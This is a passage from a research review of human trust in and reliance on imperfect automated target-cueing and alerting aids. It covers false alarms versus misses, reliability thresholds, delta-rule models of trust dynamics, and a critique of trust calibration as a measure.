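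How many wrong cues should they have accepted? The formula for the best response criterion gives an answer if both kinds of error cost the same. It depends on how well a person can tell the target from the wrongly cued object:

| Sensitivity (d') | Correct cues accepted | Wrong cues accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 96% | 42% |

Participants accepted 87% of wrong arrows, which matches the first row and so would have been reasonable for people who could barely distinguish the objects. But under the best policy, such people would also have accepted 98% of correct arrows, and participants chose correctly on only 89% of those trials. They rejected correct cues almost as often as wrong ones, which suggests an ineffective check more than a general readiness to accept cues.

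The table also treats a participant's sensitivity as fixed, though it depends partly on how carefully they look. Accepting the cue may be reasonable after a glance, even if the participant should have looked longer. Whether a longer look is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. If accepting a wrong cue were five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, a person with a d' of 1.5 should accept only 23% of the wrong cues in that experiment instead of 63%. Participants had no such incentive, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how carefully they would check before an attack.

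The pilots' choices in Conejo's study are harder to defend as good policy, because most of the highlights were wrong. With a d' of 1.5, a pilot who knew that only 40% of the highlights were correct should have accepted about 15% of the wrong ones, while a pilot who believed that 90% were correct should have accepted 76%. The pilots had no feedback from which to learn the true rate, so they may have overestimated the map's reliability rather than given it more weight than they thought it deserved.

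The experiment with the real detector may be the strongest evidence that participants accepted wrong cues too often, but this depends on how closely the wrongly marked objects resembled the target. People who can pick the right object from 40 about 90% of the time have a d' of roughly 3.5 between the target and a typical other object. If the detector's mistakes were typical objects, participants should have accepted only about 12% of them, but they accepted 79%. If the mistakes were close lookalikes with a d' of about 1.4, accepting 79% would have been the best policy. Raikwar does not report how similar the wrongly marked objects were to the target.

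In the dot experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants gave a reliable aid too little weight, which is a reason not to assume that people always rely too much on software. But those participants could form their own opinion with little effort. When checking means walking around a vehicle, searching a room or comparing tracks, people may well depend more on the aid because forming their own opinion takes more effort.

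To show that people accept cues too often, an experimenter would first have to measure how well the same people can distinguish the target from the objects that the system will wrongly mark, without a cue and with the same time to look. The experimenter would also tell them how often cues are correct and set the number of points lost for each error and each second of delay. The experimenter could then calculate the best rate of acceptance. Participants who accepted wrong cues more often than this, and earned fewer points as a result, would be depending on the cues too much. The evidence would be especially clear if they accepted objects that they almost always rejected without a cue, and did so even when checking took little time.

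## Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

The experiments with wrong cues measured how people respond to individual errors. Operators who use an aid for longer also learn what kind of errors it tends to make and adjust to them. Meyer proposed that false alarms would lower compliance, the readiness to act on the aid's marks, while misses would lower reliance, the readiness to assume it is safe when the aid marks nothing.

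When compliance falls, people check alerts before answering them, which slows their response, or ignore them altogether. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It is partly sensible, because the formal models give less weight to a mark that is often wrong, but it does harm when the alert is true. When reliance falls, people keep checking the image or instrument themselves while the aid is silent, which takes attention away from their other work.

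Meyer's proposal also implies that the two effects are independent. For example, an aid that gives false alarms but never misses anything is silent only when there is nothing to find. Its users should doubt its alerts but could safely ignore the raw data until an alert appears.

### Aids with only one kind of error

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. In each 30-second trial they had to work out a new safe range from two numbers and press a key if the needle left it. The needle left the range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid. The other three each had a different voice alert: one that was always correct, one whose only errors were false alarms, and one whose only errors were misses.

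Both imperfect aids were correct in 60% of trials. The first sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. The second sounded in only 8 of the 40 trials with a failure and in none of the 40 without one. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were correct | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
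| Silent trials with no failure | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a true alert | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The response time for the group with no aid comes from the corresponding trials. The report's text gives the first two tracking errors the other way round, which contradicts its statement that the perfect aid tended to reduce them.)

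Misses had the effects that Meyer predicted. Participants whose aid missed failures responded to true alerts as quickly as those with the perfect aid, so compliance did not fall. They watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but they tracked less accurately than people with the perfect aid.

With false alarms, people took about twice as long to respond to true alerts as they did without an aid, a clear cry-wolf effect. False alarms also lowered sensitivity significantly more than misses did. Even before the alert sounded, people tracked worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect one, although both aids were completely trustworthy when silent. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, so the two are not entirely independent. They suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and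 may lower people's opinion of the whole system.

The tracking result has another possible explanation. The aid with false alarms sounded in 90% of trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Participants knew they would probably have to check the gauge soon, so it made sense to work out the safe range in advance. Doing so would have disrupted their tracking even if they fully trusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues found the same pattern in trials with no alert, but participants could not have known at the start that those trials would stay quiet. The researchers doubted that participants prepared this way because responses were slow, but people may prepare and still need time to check.

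Participants with the false-alarm aid accepted 93% of the true alerts, but also 35% of the false ones. According to the formula for the best criterion, someone with a d' of 3.03 who knows that 56% of alerts are true should accept about 94% of the true ones and only 7% of the false ones. These participants therefore lost time checking alerts but still made many avoidable errors. They may have read the gauge hastily because they also had to keep tracking.

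### Why other experiments disagree

The evidence from drone simulators is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens, pilots flew a simulated drone and searched for targets while an aid monitored four gauges. A higher miss rate affected only reliance, while a higher false alarm rate appeared to affect both reliance and compliance, although the statistical evidence was weak. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) examined an aid that detected military targets. Dixon and colleagues report that, in an earlier account of this work, false alarms disrupted the pilots' other tasks at least as much as misses did.

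Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found the opposite effect on a second task. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. The alert was correct for 75% of aircraft in both experiments, but its errors were split evenly between false alarms and misses in one and included four false alarms for every miss in the other. With more false alarms, pilots complied less with the alert but tracked better.

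The two aids in that study differed much less than those in the gauge experiment. When the alert gave only a yes or no, 78% of alerts were correct with evenly divided errors and 72% with more false alarms. The share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%, so pilots could trust silence more while the alerts became only slightly less reliable. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, nearly half the alerts from the false-alarm aid were wrong. The harm from false alarms may depend on how many an operator has to check and how much work each check takes. Comparing two separate experiments is also weaker evidence than randomly assigning pilots from one pool to the two alerts.

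In *New Alternative Methods in Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition*, Maltz and Shinar (2003) varied the false alarms and misses of a target-cueing aid separately. Wickens and Colcombe cite the results as broadly supporting Meyer's distinction, with false alarms lowering compliance and misses lowering reliance. They also cite the study as evidence that people may keep using a poor aid when they would do better to ignore it. People can therefore become less dependent on a poor aid but still use it too much.

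### A gunner who also operates a robot

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested AiTR in a simulated tank. The 24 students searched for targets from the gunner's station, found others through a robot's camera, and answered questions meant to represent talk among the crew. Software cued the direction of hostile soldiers with a dot on the screen and a vibration from a belt around the waist. It never cued neutral civilians, whom the students also had to report.

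Each participant completed three 15-minute runs, with 10 hostile and 10 neutral targets per run at the gunner's station. For half of the participants, the software cued all 10 hostile targets and gave 8 false alarms. For the others, it cued only 2 hostile targets and gave no false alarms. Like the aids in the gauge experiment, both versions were 60% reliable, but the first gave nine times as many cues as the second.

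The robot drove itself in two of the runs, and in the third the participant steered it. These are the averages across all three:

| Targets found | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, at the gunner's station | 66% | 55% |
| Neutral, never cued | 36% | 49% |
| Through the robot's camera | 77% | 76% |

Chen and Terrence report no significant overall difference between the two versions on any of these measures. The averages show that participants did not simply follow the software. Those with the false-alarm version missed a third of the hostile targets, although the software cued all of them. Those with the miss-prone version found at least 43% of the uncued hostile targets, a minimum that assumes they found every cued one.

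Participants found fewer neutral targets (civilians) with the false-alarm version, perhaps because they spent more time checking cues or because the cues drew their attention away from the rest of the scene. Chen and Terrence treat the number of neutral targets found as a sign of how much attention people gave the gunner's station. But someone could look at that station constantly and still miss neutral targets while following 18 cues, 8 of them false.

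*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* also describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers that had an unaided condition. Twenty students found more hostile targets with cues that were always correct than without cues, but they found fewer of the neutral targets, which were not cued. The 2008 experiment had no unaided condition, so it cannot show whether either imperfect version was better than no aid.

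### Attentional control and spatial ability

The clearest differences in the 2008 experiment were between participants who rated their attentional control as high and those who rated it as low on a 21-item questionnaire about focusing and switching attention. The high group found more hostile targets with the miss-prone version, while the low group found more with the version prone to false alarms. Performance with the robot followed the same pattern.

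Chen and Terrence suggest that people with high attentional control were confident that they could handle several tasks themselves, so they disregarded many cues when some were false and searched for themselves when the software missed targets. People with low attentional control found it harder to divide their attention and relied on the software in both conditions. This worked well when the software cued every hostile target, but badly when it cued only two. If this explanation is right, which kind of error does more harm depends partly on the operator, which might help explain why earlier experiments disagreed.

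The two groups rated their trust in the software similarly, even if they used it differently. This fits the self-confidence explanation, since two people who trust an aid equally may use it differently if only one of them thinks they can manage without it. But Chen and Terrence did not measure self-confidence.

Chen and Terrence's sample is too small to settle whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Judging from the reported statistics, they divided 24 people into eight groups of about three, by the type of error the software made, attentional control and spatial ability. They also report a significant interaction between attentional control and error type for neutral targets, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.08. Their results for hostile targets and the robot do meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

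People with higher spatial ability, as measured by three tests, found significantly more hostile targets. They also tended to prefer the vibrating belt, while people with lower spatial ability preferred the dot on the screen. Chen and Terrence think that preferring the dot may have made people miss targets, because looking at it took their eyes off the scene.

### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and concluded that an aid that is correct less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, examined this figure for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to judge software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other.

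Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies. A comparison scored 1 if people performed significantly better with the aid, −1 if they performed significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2. A straight line through the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. But statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so a large loss in a small study could score 0.

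Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the size of each effect. They used Cohen's d, which is the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. Their 34 comparisons came from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. The best-fitting line was

Cohen's d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%.

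The tasks included flying aircraft and drones, driving, air traffic control, baggage screening, combat identification and artificial visual search. Some of the studies closest to target cueing are missing from the second analysis because they lacked a suitable unaided comparison. For example, Maltz and Shinar compared unaided search only with the average for several aids of different reliability.

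The evidence that poor aids do harm is also narrow. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies by the same research group, one of them the gauge experiment. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing point to estimate.

In their table, the same two studies supplied every comparison with an aid below 67% reliability, and in both of them people had several tasks at once. The analysis therefore also cannot separate the effect of low reliability from the effect of those tasks. In one of the two studies, people did slightly worse even with an aid that was 80% reliable. People who had only one task did better with the aid in every comparison, but none of those aids was less than 67% reliable.

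### Cues on simulated tanks

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) tested a wider range of cue reliability in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of simulated grassland scenes, with no time limit. The system put a tank icon above objects it identified as tanks. For one group its only errors were misses (tanks without icons), and for the other they were false alarms (houses with icons). Everyone also searched some scenes without any icons.

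Each participant used six versions of the system, which were 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% reliable. Reliability was the share of 36 objects that the system treated correctly. At 25% reliability, the group with misses had 36 tanks to find, of which the system marked only 9. The group with false alarms had 9 tanks and 27 houses, all of them marked.

When the aid missed tanks, people missed no more of them than they did without icons, even at 25% reliability. False alarms made people miss more tanks, especially distant ones, even when there were relatively few false alarms. Both results contradict a general 70% reliability threshold, since an aid far below it did not reduce accuracy and an aid that made relatively few errors could. People working with an aid that missed tanks kept up their accuracy by searching for longer, and they reported more mental fatigue. With false alarms, they spent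 less time on each scene as the aid became less reliable.

Monfort and colleagues suggest that the false icons overwhelmed people and made them give up. They also report that people became more likely to accept false cues as reliability fell, which would be the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. However, they measured acceptance by whether each click landed on a tank, and that measure would rise even if people's behaviour did not change.

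If people clicked on 95% of marked tanks and 10% of marked houses at both reliability levels, about 2% of their clicks would be wrong at 85% reliability (30 tanks and 6 houses marked) and 24% at 25% reliability (9 tanks and 27 houses marked). The reported increase in wrong clicks therefore does not show that people complied more readily with false cues. The increase in missed tanks is easier to interpret, because every tank in the false-alarm group had an icon. People were rejecting or overlooking more correct cues, as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

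The number of real tanks also fell from 36 to 9 in the false-alarm group as reliability dropped, but stayed at 36 in the other group. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and scenes with fewer tanks take fewer clicks to finish. These effects may explain some of the extra misses and shorter searches that Monfort and colleagues attribute to false alarms.

Their review also covers earlier experiments whose results differ from their own. Some found false alarms and misses about equally harmful, and in a few, people trusted a system with many false alarms more than one with many misses. In a search experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011), people did better with a system that missed 70% of targets than with no system. This is plausible when a scene holds many targets, because each one the system marks correctly leaves one fewer for the person to find.

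### Why no single cut-off can work

Monfort and colleagues conclude that the minimum reliability depends on the distance to the target, the type of error and the measure of performance. It also depends on what counts as a correct response by the system. Each of their scenes contained at least 36 trees and buildings that the system correctly left unmarked. If these counted as correct responses, the false-alarm version with a reliability of 25% would be about 93% reliable with no change to the display.

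Using the share of marks that are correct would not solve the problem. In the data that Rein and colleagues collected, this share was not reliably related to how much an aid helped. In visual search experiments by St. John and Manes (2002), people performed much better with one system than without it, even though only 23% of its marks were correct. In the gauge experiment, 56% of the false-alarm aid's alerts were correct, and people performed much worse.

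A cue in a large scene can be worth checking even if it is probably wrong, because it replaces a long search with a short inspection. An alert about a single gauge doesn't narrow down where to look, so a false one only adds work. In Warden and colleagues' search model, checking every cue saves time if at least about half of the cues are correct in a scene with 32 non-target objects, or about 91% in a scene with only 5.

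### Trust in an aid and a teammate

Operators do not always blame the aid for its errors, particularly if they never learn which of its marks were wrong. Knocton (2020), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, explains that designers usually make aids for finding underwater mines in sonar images mark objects readily to avoid missing a mine, and that the resulting false alarms tend to reduce trust and reliance.

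A mine-detection experiment at Dalhousie University in 2023 added a second adviser. Fifty students examined 340 sonar images. For each one, they gave a first impression, saw advice from an aid and a "co-commander", and then gave a final answer. They believed the co-commander was another participant, but the researchers had programmed the advice. The aid was wrong in about 30% of trials for everyone. For half the students, it gave false alarms in 25% of trials and missed mines in 5.6%, and for the other half these rates were reversed. The co-commander was wrong in 27% of trials, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses.

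Trust in the aid fell during the experiment, and the type of error did not significantly affect it. But students whose aid gave fewer false alarms trusted the co-commander more, and their confidence in their own ability rose over time. The other group's confidence did not change significantly.

The researchers suggest that an aid with many misses made the students and the co-commander look better by comparison. When either of them pointed to a possible mine that the aid had not marked, the student could credit the person who noticed it. Students got no feedback right after each image, so they often could not know that a box was a false alarm. False alarms may reduce trust more when people can see at once that they are false, as in the gauge experiment, where the screen showed after every trial whether the answer was right.

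The difference in trust in the co-commander was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the researchers ran several such tests, so it could be a chance result. They reported only ratings of trust and confidence, which do not show whether students followed the aid's boxes more or less often. An aid's misses could reduce compliance as well as reliance if they do raise operators' self-confidence, because a more confident operator has less reason to accept a mark they disagree with.

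## How trust follows a system's reliability over time

Operators learn how far to trust a cueing system partly by watching it succeed and fail. Two operators who see the same number of errors may trust the system differently because the errors come at different times. Researchers study this by asking people to rate their trust repeatedly, often after every trial, and comparing the ratings with what the system has just done.

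### Why one rating at the end is not enough

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this a snapshot and point out that two people can give the same rating while one is gaining trust and the other is losing it. They may therefore use the aid differently later.

In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could control by hand or automatically, and rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply when it failed on trials 26 and 40. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, adds that trust recovered promptly once the pump worked again, and that it began to rise during a long run of failures, probably because people had got used to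 a faulty pump. A single questionnaire during that run would have shown that trust was low but not that it was rising.

### A rule in which failures weigh more

Psychologists often model this kind of learning with the delta rule, one of several models that Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, apply to judgements of reliability. After each event, a person's estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what has just happened, which means towards 100 after a success and towards 0 after a failure. A larger fraction for failures makes them weigh more. If T is trust on a scale from 0 to 100, the rule might be:

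After a success: new T = T + 0.1 × (100 − T)

After a failure: new T = T − 0.3 × T

The fractions 0.1 and 0.3 are only an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that an operator starts at 50 and sees ten marks, of which only the sixth is wrong:

| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (wrong) | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | 55 | 60 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 49 | 54 | 59 | 63 | 67 |

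The one failure cancels the gains from the five successes before it. Trust would have ended at 74 if the wrong mark had come second and at 56 if it had come last. The system is right nine times out of ten in each case, so a single rating at the end would depend heavily on when the error happened.

With a system that is correct 90% of the time, this rule keeps trust at about 75 on average in the long run. If the rule used the same fraction for failures and successes, the average would be 90, equal to the system's reliability. Extra weight on failures therefore causes undertrust that persists even after thousands of trials.

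*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents trust with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters can serve as weighted tallies of successes and failures. As the tallies grow, each new event changes the average less, so trust stabilizes. Under the delta rule, by contrast, the hundredth failure lowers trust as much as the first if trust was equally high before each.

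### Forty trials with a recognition aid

Yang and colleagues tracked the trust of 75 people who used an aid in a memory task. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, spent four minutes writing about famous people, and then did 40 trials in which they had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they chose on their own, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was correct in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

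The change in trust depended on who had been right:

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust rose more when the aid corrected a participant's mistake than when it confirmed a right answer. It fell most when participants gave up a right answer because of the aid's wrong advice, and significantly less when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues find this disconcerting because the aid's error was equally bad in both cases and only the participant's response differed. An operator who catches a false cue may similarly lose less trust in the aid, although the next false cue could be harder to catch.

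These participants always found out when the aid had been wrong. In the field, an operator who overlooks a camouflaged vehicle that the software has also missed gets no such feedback. The lack of an alert seems to confirm the operator's judgement, so a failure that would have lost a participant 4 points in this experiment might look like a success.

It took nearly three successes to make up for one failure. Yang and colleagues see this as further evidence that failures affect trust more strongly than successes. But some of the asymmetry would appear even in someone who gave both the same weight. A person whose trust is at 80 has 20 points to gain and 80 to lose, so if the delta rule moves trust by the same fraction of the available distance in either direction, a failure lowers trust four times as much as a success raises it. An aid that is correct 80% of the time has four successes for every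 failure, so once trust has levelled off, the average drop must be four times the average rise for the changes to cancel out.

The level at which trust settles is a better test of whether people overweight failures. After the last trial, the three groups' ratings were in the right order, but all were below the aid's true reliability:

| Aid's reliability | Rating after the last trial | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
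|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |

This would be consistent with overweighting failures. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be flawless. However, the top of the rating scale meant "I trust it completely", which is not the same as believing the aid is always correct. The same people afterwards filled in two standard questionnaires, which gave lower figures. Depending on the scale, users of the 80% aid undertrusted it by 6 or 26 points.

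It is also unclear whether trust had settled after 40 trials, which took most participants about nine minutes. Yang and colleagues found that reliability did not significantly affect the size of the changes in trust. If an average success adds 1.6 points and an average failure subtracts 4.3, trust holds steady only with an aid that is correct about 73% of the time, and it would still have been rising with the two more reliable aids.

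### Errors early or late in a session

A detector's reliability can change during a mission if the weather worsens or the search moves from desert to forest. Sanchez studied the timing of errors by having people drive a simulated farm vehicle with an alarm that warned of obstacles. The alarm made its errors either throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half. People gave lower ratings of trust and reliability when the errors were more recent, as the delta rule predicts. Older adults adjusted their behaviour to the alarm as well as younger ones did, but took longer.

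Some researchers have proposed that the first failure after a period of good performance is especially damaging to trust. Sanchez describes the evidence for this as limited, with studies on both sides. The delta rule produces a similar pattern without treating the first failure differently. With the fractions used above, a failure lowers trust by 24 points when trust is at 80 but by only 15 when it is at 50, and trust is usually highest just before the first failure.

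### Drops and recoveries in a ship classification task

The most detailed evidence on changing reliability comes from experiments in which students sorted ships on a map into six classes. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of these experiments, and Strickland and colleagues reanalysed them with a third. The task is closer to target recognition than a memory test is, but students applied written rules to information on a display and did not have to find anything in an image.

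For each ship, the student chose a class, saw the aid's recommendation and decided whether to accept it. The screen then showed the right answer, and the student estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The aid's reliability changed without warning:

- In one experiment it began at 90% or 60% for 40 ships, and was then 75% for the remaining 80.
- In another it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, while a comparison group had a constant 75%.
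- In the third it was 90% for 40 ships, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

Estimates moved towards the true value after each change, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The outcome for the latest ship also had a large effect on them. Strickland and colleagues compared seven models of learning on data from 240 students, and a delta rule with two speeds did best overall. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally uses the slow one. If the two differ enough to suggest that the aid has changed, the person switches to the fast one.

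In several groups, the fitted slow estimate moved about 3% of the way towards each new outcome. At that rate, it closes half the gap to a new level of reliability after about 23 ships, and 70% after 40. In other groups the rate was only 1%, and closing half the gap would take about 69 ships. The fast estimate, at a rate of around 35%, closes half the gap in two ships but swings widely after a single error. For software that marks one object a minute, the slow estimate would take between 20 minutes and more than an hour to close half the gap, and the operator would have to find out whether each mark was correct.

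Hutchinson and colleagues found that a period of low reliability reduced students' estimates of the aid's reliability even after the aid had recovered. This could be because students updated their estimates slowly. In the group whose aid fell to 50%, the fitted rate was 2% of the remaining gap per ship, so about a fifth of the gap between estimated and actual reliability would remain after all 80 ships of the recovery. Students' estimates and behaviour also diverged after a period of low reliability. In general, students were more likely to accept advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own judgement, so acceptance depended on their self-confidence as well as the aid's record.

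People differed a great deal in how they updated their estimates. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the two-speed or the ordinary delta rule fitted between 26% and 61% best, depending on the group. Others changed their estimates in occasional jumps. When the aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70%, nearly half of these students were best described as not updating at all. The drop added only eight errors in 40 ships, which is easy to mistake for bad luck.

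### Gradual changes that ratings did not follow

Trust ratings followed reliability even less when it changed slowly. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) used a blue-or-orange judgement task much like Bartlett and McCarley's. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, in steps of 10 percentage points. The 80 people in the analysis gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. They rated their trust in the aid every ten trials but got no feedback on individual answers.

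In the 2024 experiment by Holland and colleagues, rated trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ. A similar earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. In the 2024 experiment, however, people's use of the aid, measured by how often they switched to its answer when it contradicted their own, did change with its reliability. This share rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the worsening one. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant alone. Use therefore shifted by only 10 to 15 points in total, while the aid's reliability changed by 50.

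Even this small shift does not prove that participants noticed the change, because they may have switched more often simply because they were less confident on the trials where they disagreed with the aid. People tend to feel less sure of wrong answers, and anyone who disagrees with an aid that is always right is wrong. Disagreeing with an aid that is right half the time does not make a person any more likely to be wrong.

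In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the design with feedback after every trial. People who began with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with a poor one, but neither group's trust followed the later changes in reliability. By the last block, the group with higher trust was using an aid that was no better than chance. People's accuracy did follow the aid's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that people kept relying on it. A person who follows advice equally often throughout will score worse as the advice gets worse, so these scores do not show that anyone adjusted how much they relied on the aid.

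Two differences could explain why the ship classifiers adjusted when these participants did not. Some of the changes in the ship task were large and sudden, so a run of errors stood out. The ship classifiers were also asked a more specific question. Someone who has just seen an error and must estimate the chance that the next answer will be correct has a reason to think about the aid's record. Rating a general statement such as "I can trust the automated system" may instead bring to mind an impression formed much earlier. Repeated questions could therefore make people look better calibrated than they would be in ordinary use.

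### Drone operators and military aviators

Two studies by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether soldiers respond to a difference between 70% and 90% reliability. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* by Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), 22 qualified drone operators flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator. Their main job was to search for a high-value target in an area crowded with civilians. They were also trying out a target identification aid that sent alerts about armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared. The aid had 90% accuracy and 10% false positives for half of the operators, and 70% accuracy and 30% false positives for the others.

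The two groups gave similar scores on both trust questionnaires (p = 0.77 and p = 0.82) but differed on two single items. Operators with the better aid were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. Single items are weak evidence when the full questionnaires show no difference, and Wilson and colleagues conclude that their way of manipulating trust did not work as designed.

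The study may have been too small to find a difference. Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic interfered with recruitment. With 11 people per group, even a difference of a full standard deviation has only about a 60% chance of reaching significance. One mission may also give operators too little experience with the aid. If each aid gave ten alerts, for example, the better one would typically give one false alert and the worse one three.

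Tired operators seemed to distinguish more sharply between the aids. The gap in trust was 5.0 points among the most fatigued, 1.4 in the middle group and 0.4 among the least fatigued. But this analysis divided 22 people into six groups, and most had come to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours, so it provides little evidence about rested operators. The researchers also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions but report no results, so the study cannot show whether operators' use of the aid followed its reliability when their questionnaire answers did not.

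Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared trust ratings with use of automation. Seventeen Army aviators simultaneously tracked a moving target with a joystick, managed resources, monitored a system and answered communications. They had no imagery to search. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four runs of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

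Aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each run predicted how long they left it on. Their use depended much more on the type of task. Without a prompt, they handed over resource management in 59 of 68 cases, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

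Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, and conclude that trust ratings alone are not enough to predict whether aviators will use automation. But a sample of 17 people is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, perhaps as high as 0.5, between a person's general trust and their use of the automation. Similar use at both levels of reliability may also have been sensible. Aviators scored higher the more they used the automation, so even the 70% reliable version may have been better than doing all four tasks by hand.

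### Objections to calibration as a measure

All of these studies treat a close match between trust and reliability as the ideal. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers now apply this ideal far beyond the industrial systems it was developed for.

Part of their criticism is that researchers often measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance by counting how often people agree with an AI system, though the two concepts are different. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people supervising automation, also notes that recent papers use such terms interchangeably. The experiments above show why this is risky. Holland and colleagues found that use changed when rated trust did not, and among the aviators the two were unrelated.

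An agreement rate can also match the system's reliability when many of the individual choices are wrong. Suppose that a system marks 100 objects and that 80 of the marks are correct. Three operators might respond as follows:

| Operator | Correct marks accepted | False marks accepted | Total accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 76 | 4 | 80 | 8 |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 32 |
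| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

The second operator makes four times as many errors as the first, and would do better to copy the third. Agreement rate hides this, because by that measure the first two operators are perfectly calibrated and the third trusts the system too much. Average trust ratings have the same weakness, because an operator who gives a rating of 80 may be doubting the wrong marks.

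Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that trust may be the wrong goal. Calibrating trust requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system and a fixed set of options. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks an AI system for the shorter path. The answer is correct and the hiker trusts it, but the path has no shelter from an approaching storm, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might have been better, but a measure of trust in the recommendation would not show this. Likewise, an operator could be right to believe that a marked vehicle is a missile launcher and still be wrong to call for an attack, for instance if civilians are nearby or a second sensor pass would settle a doubt about the vehicle's identity.

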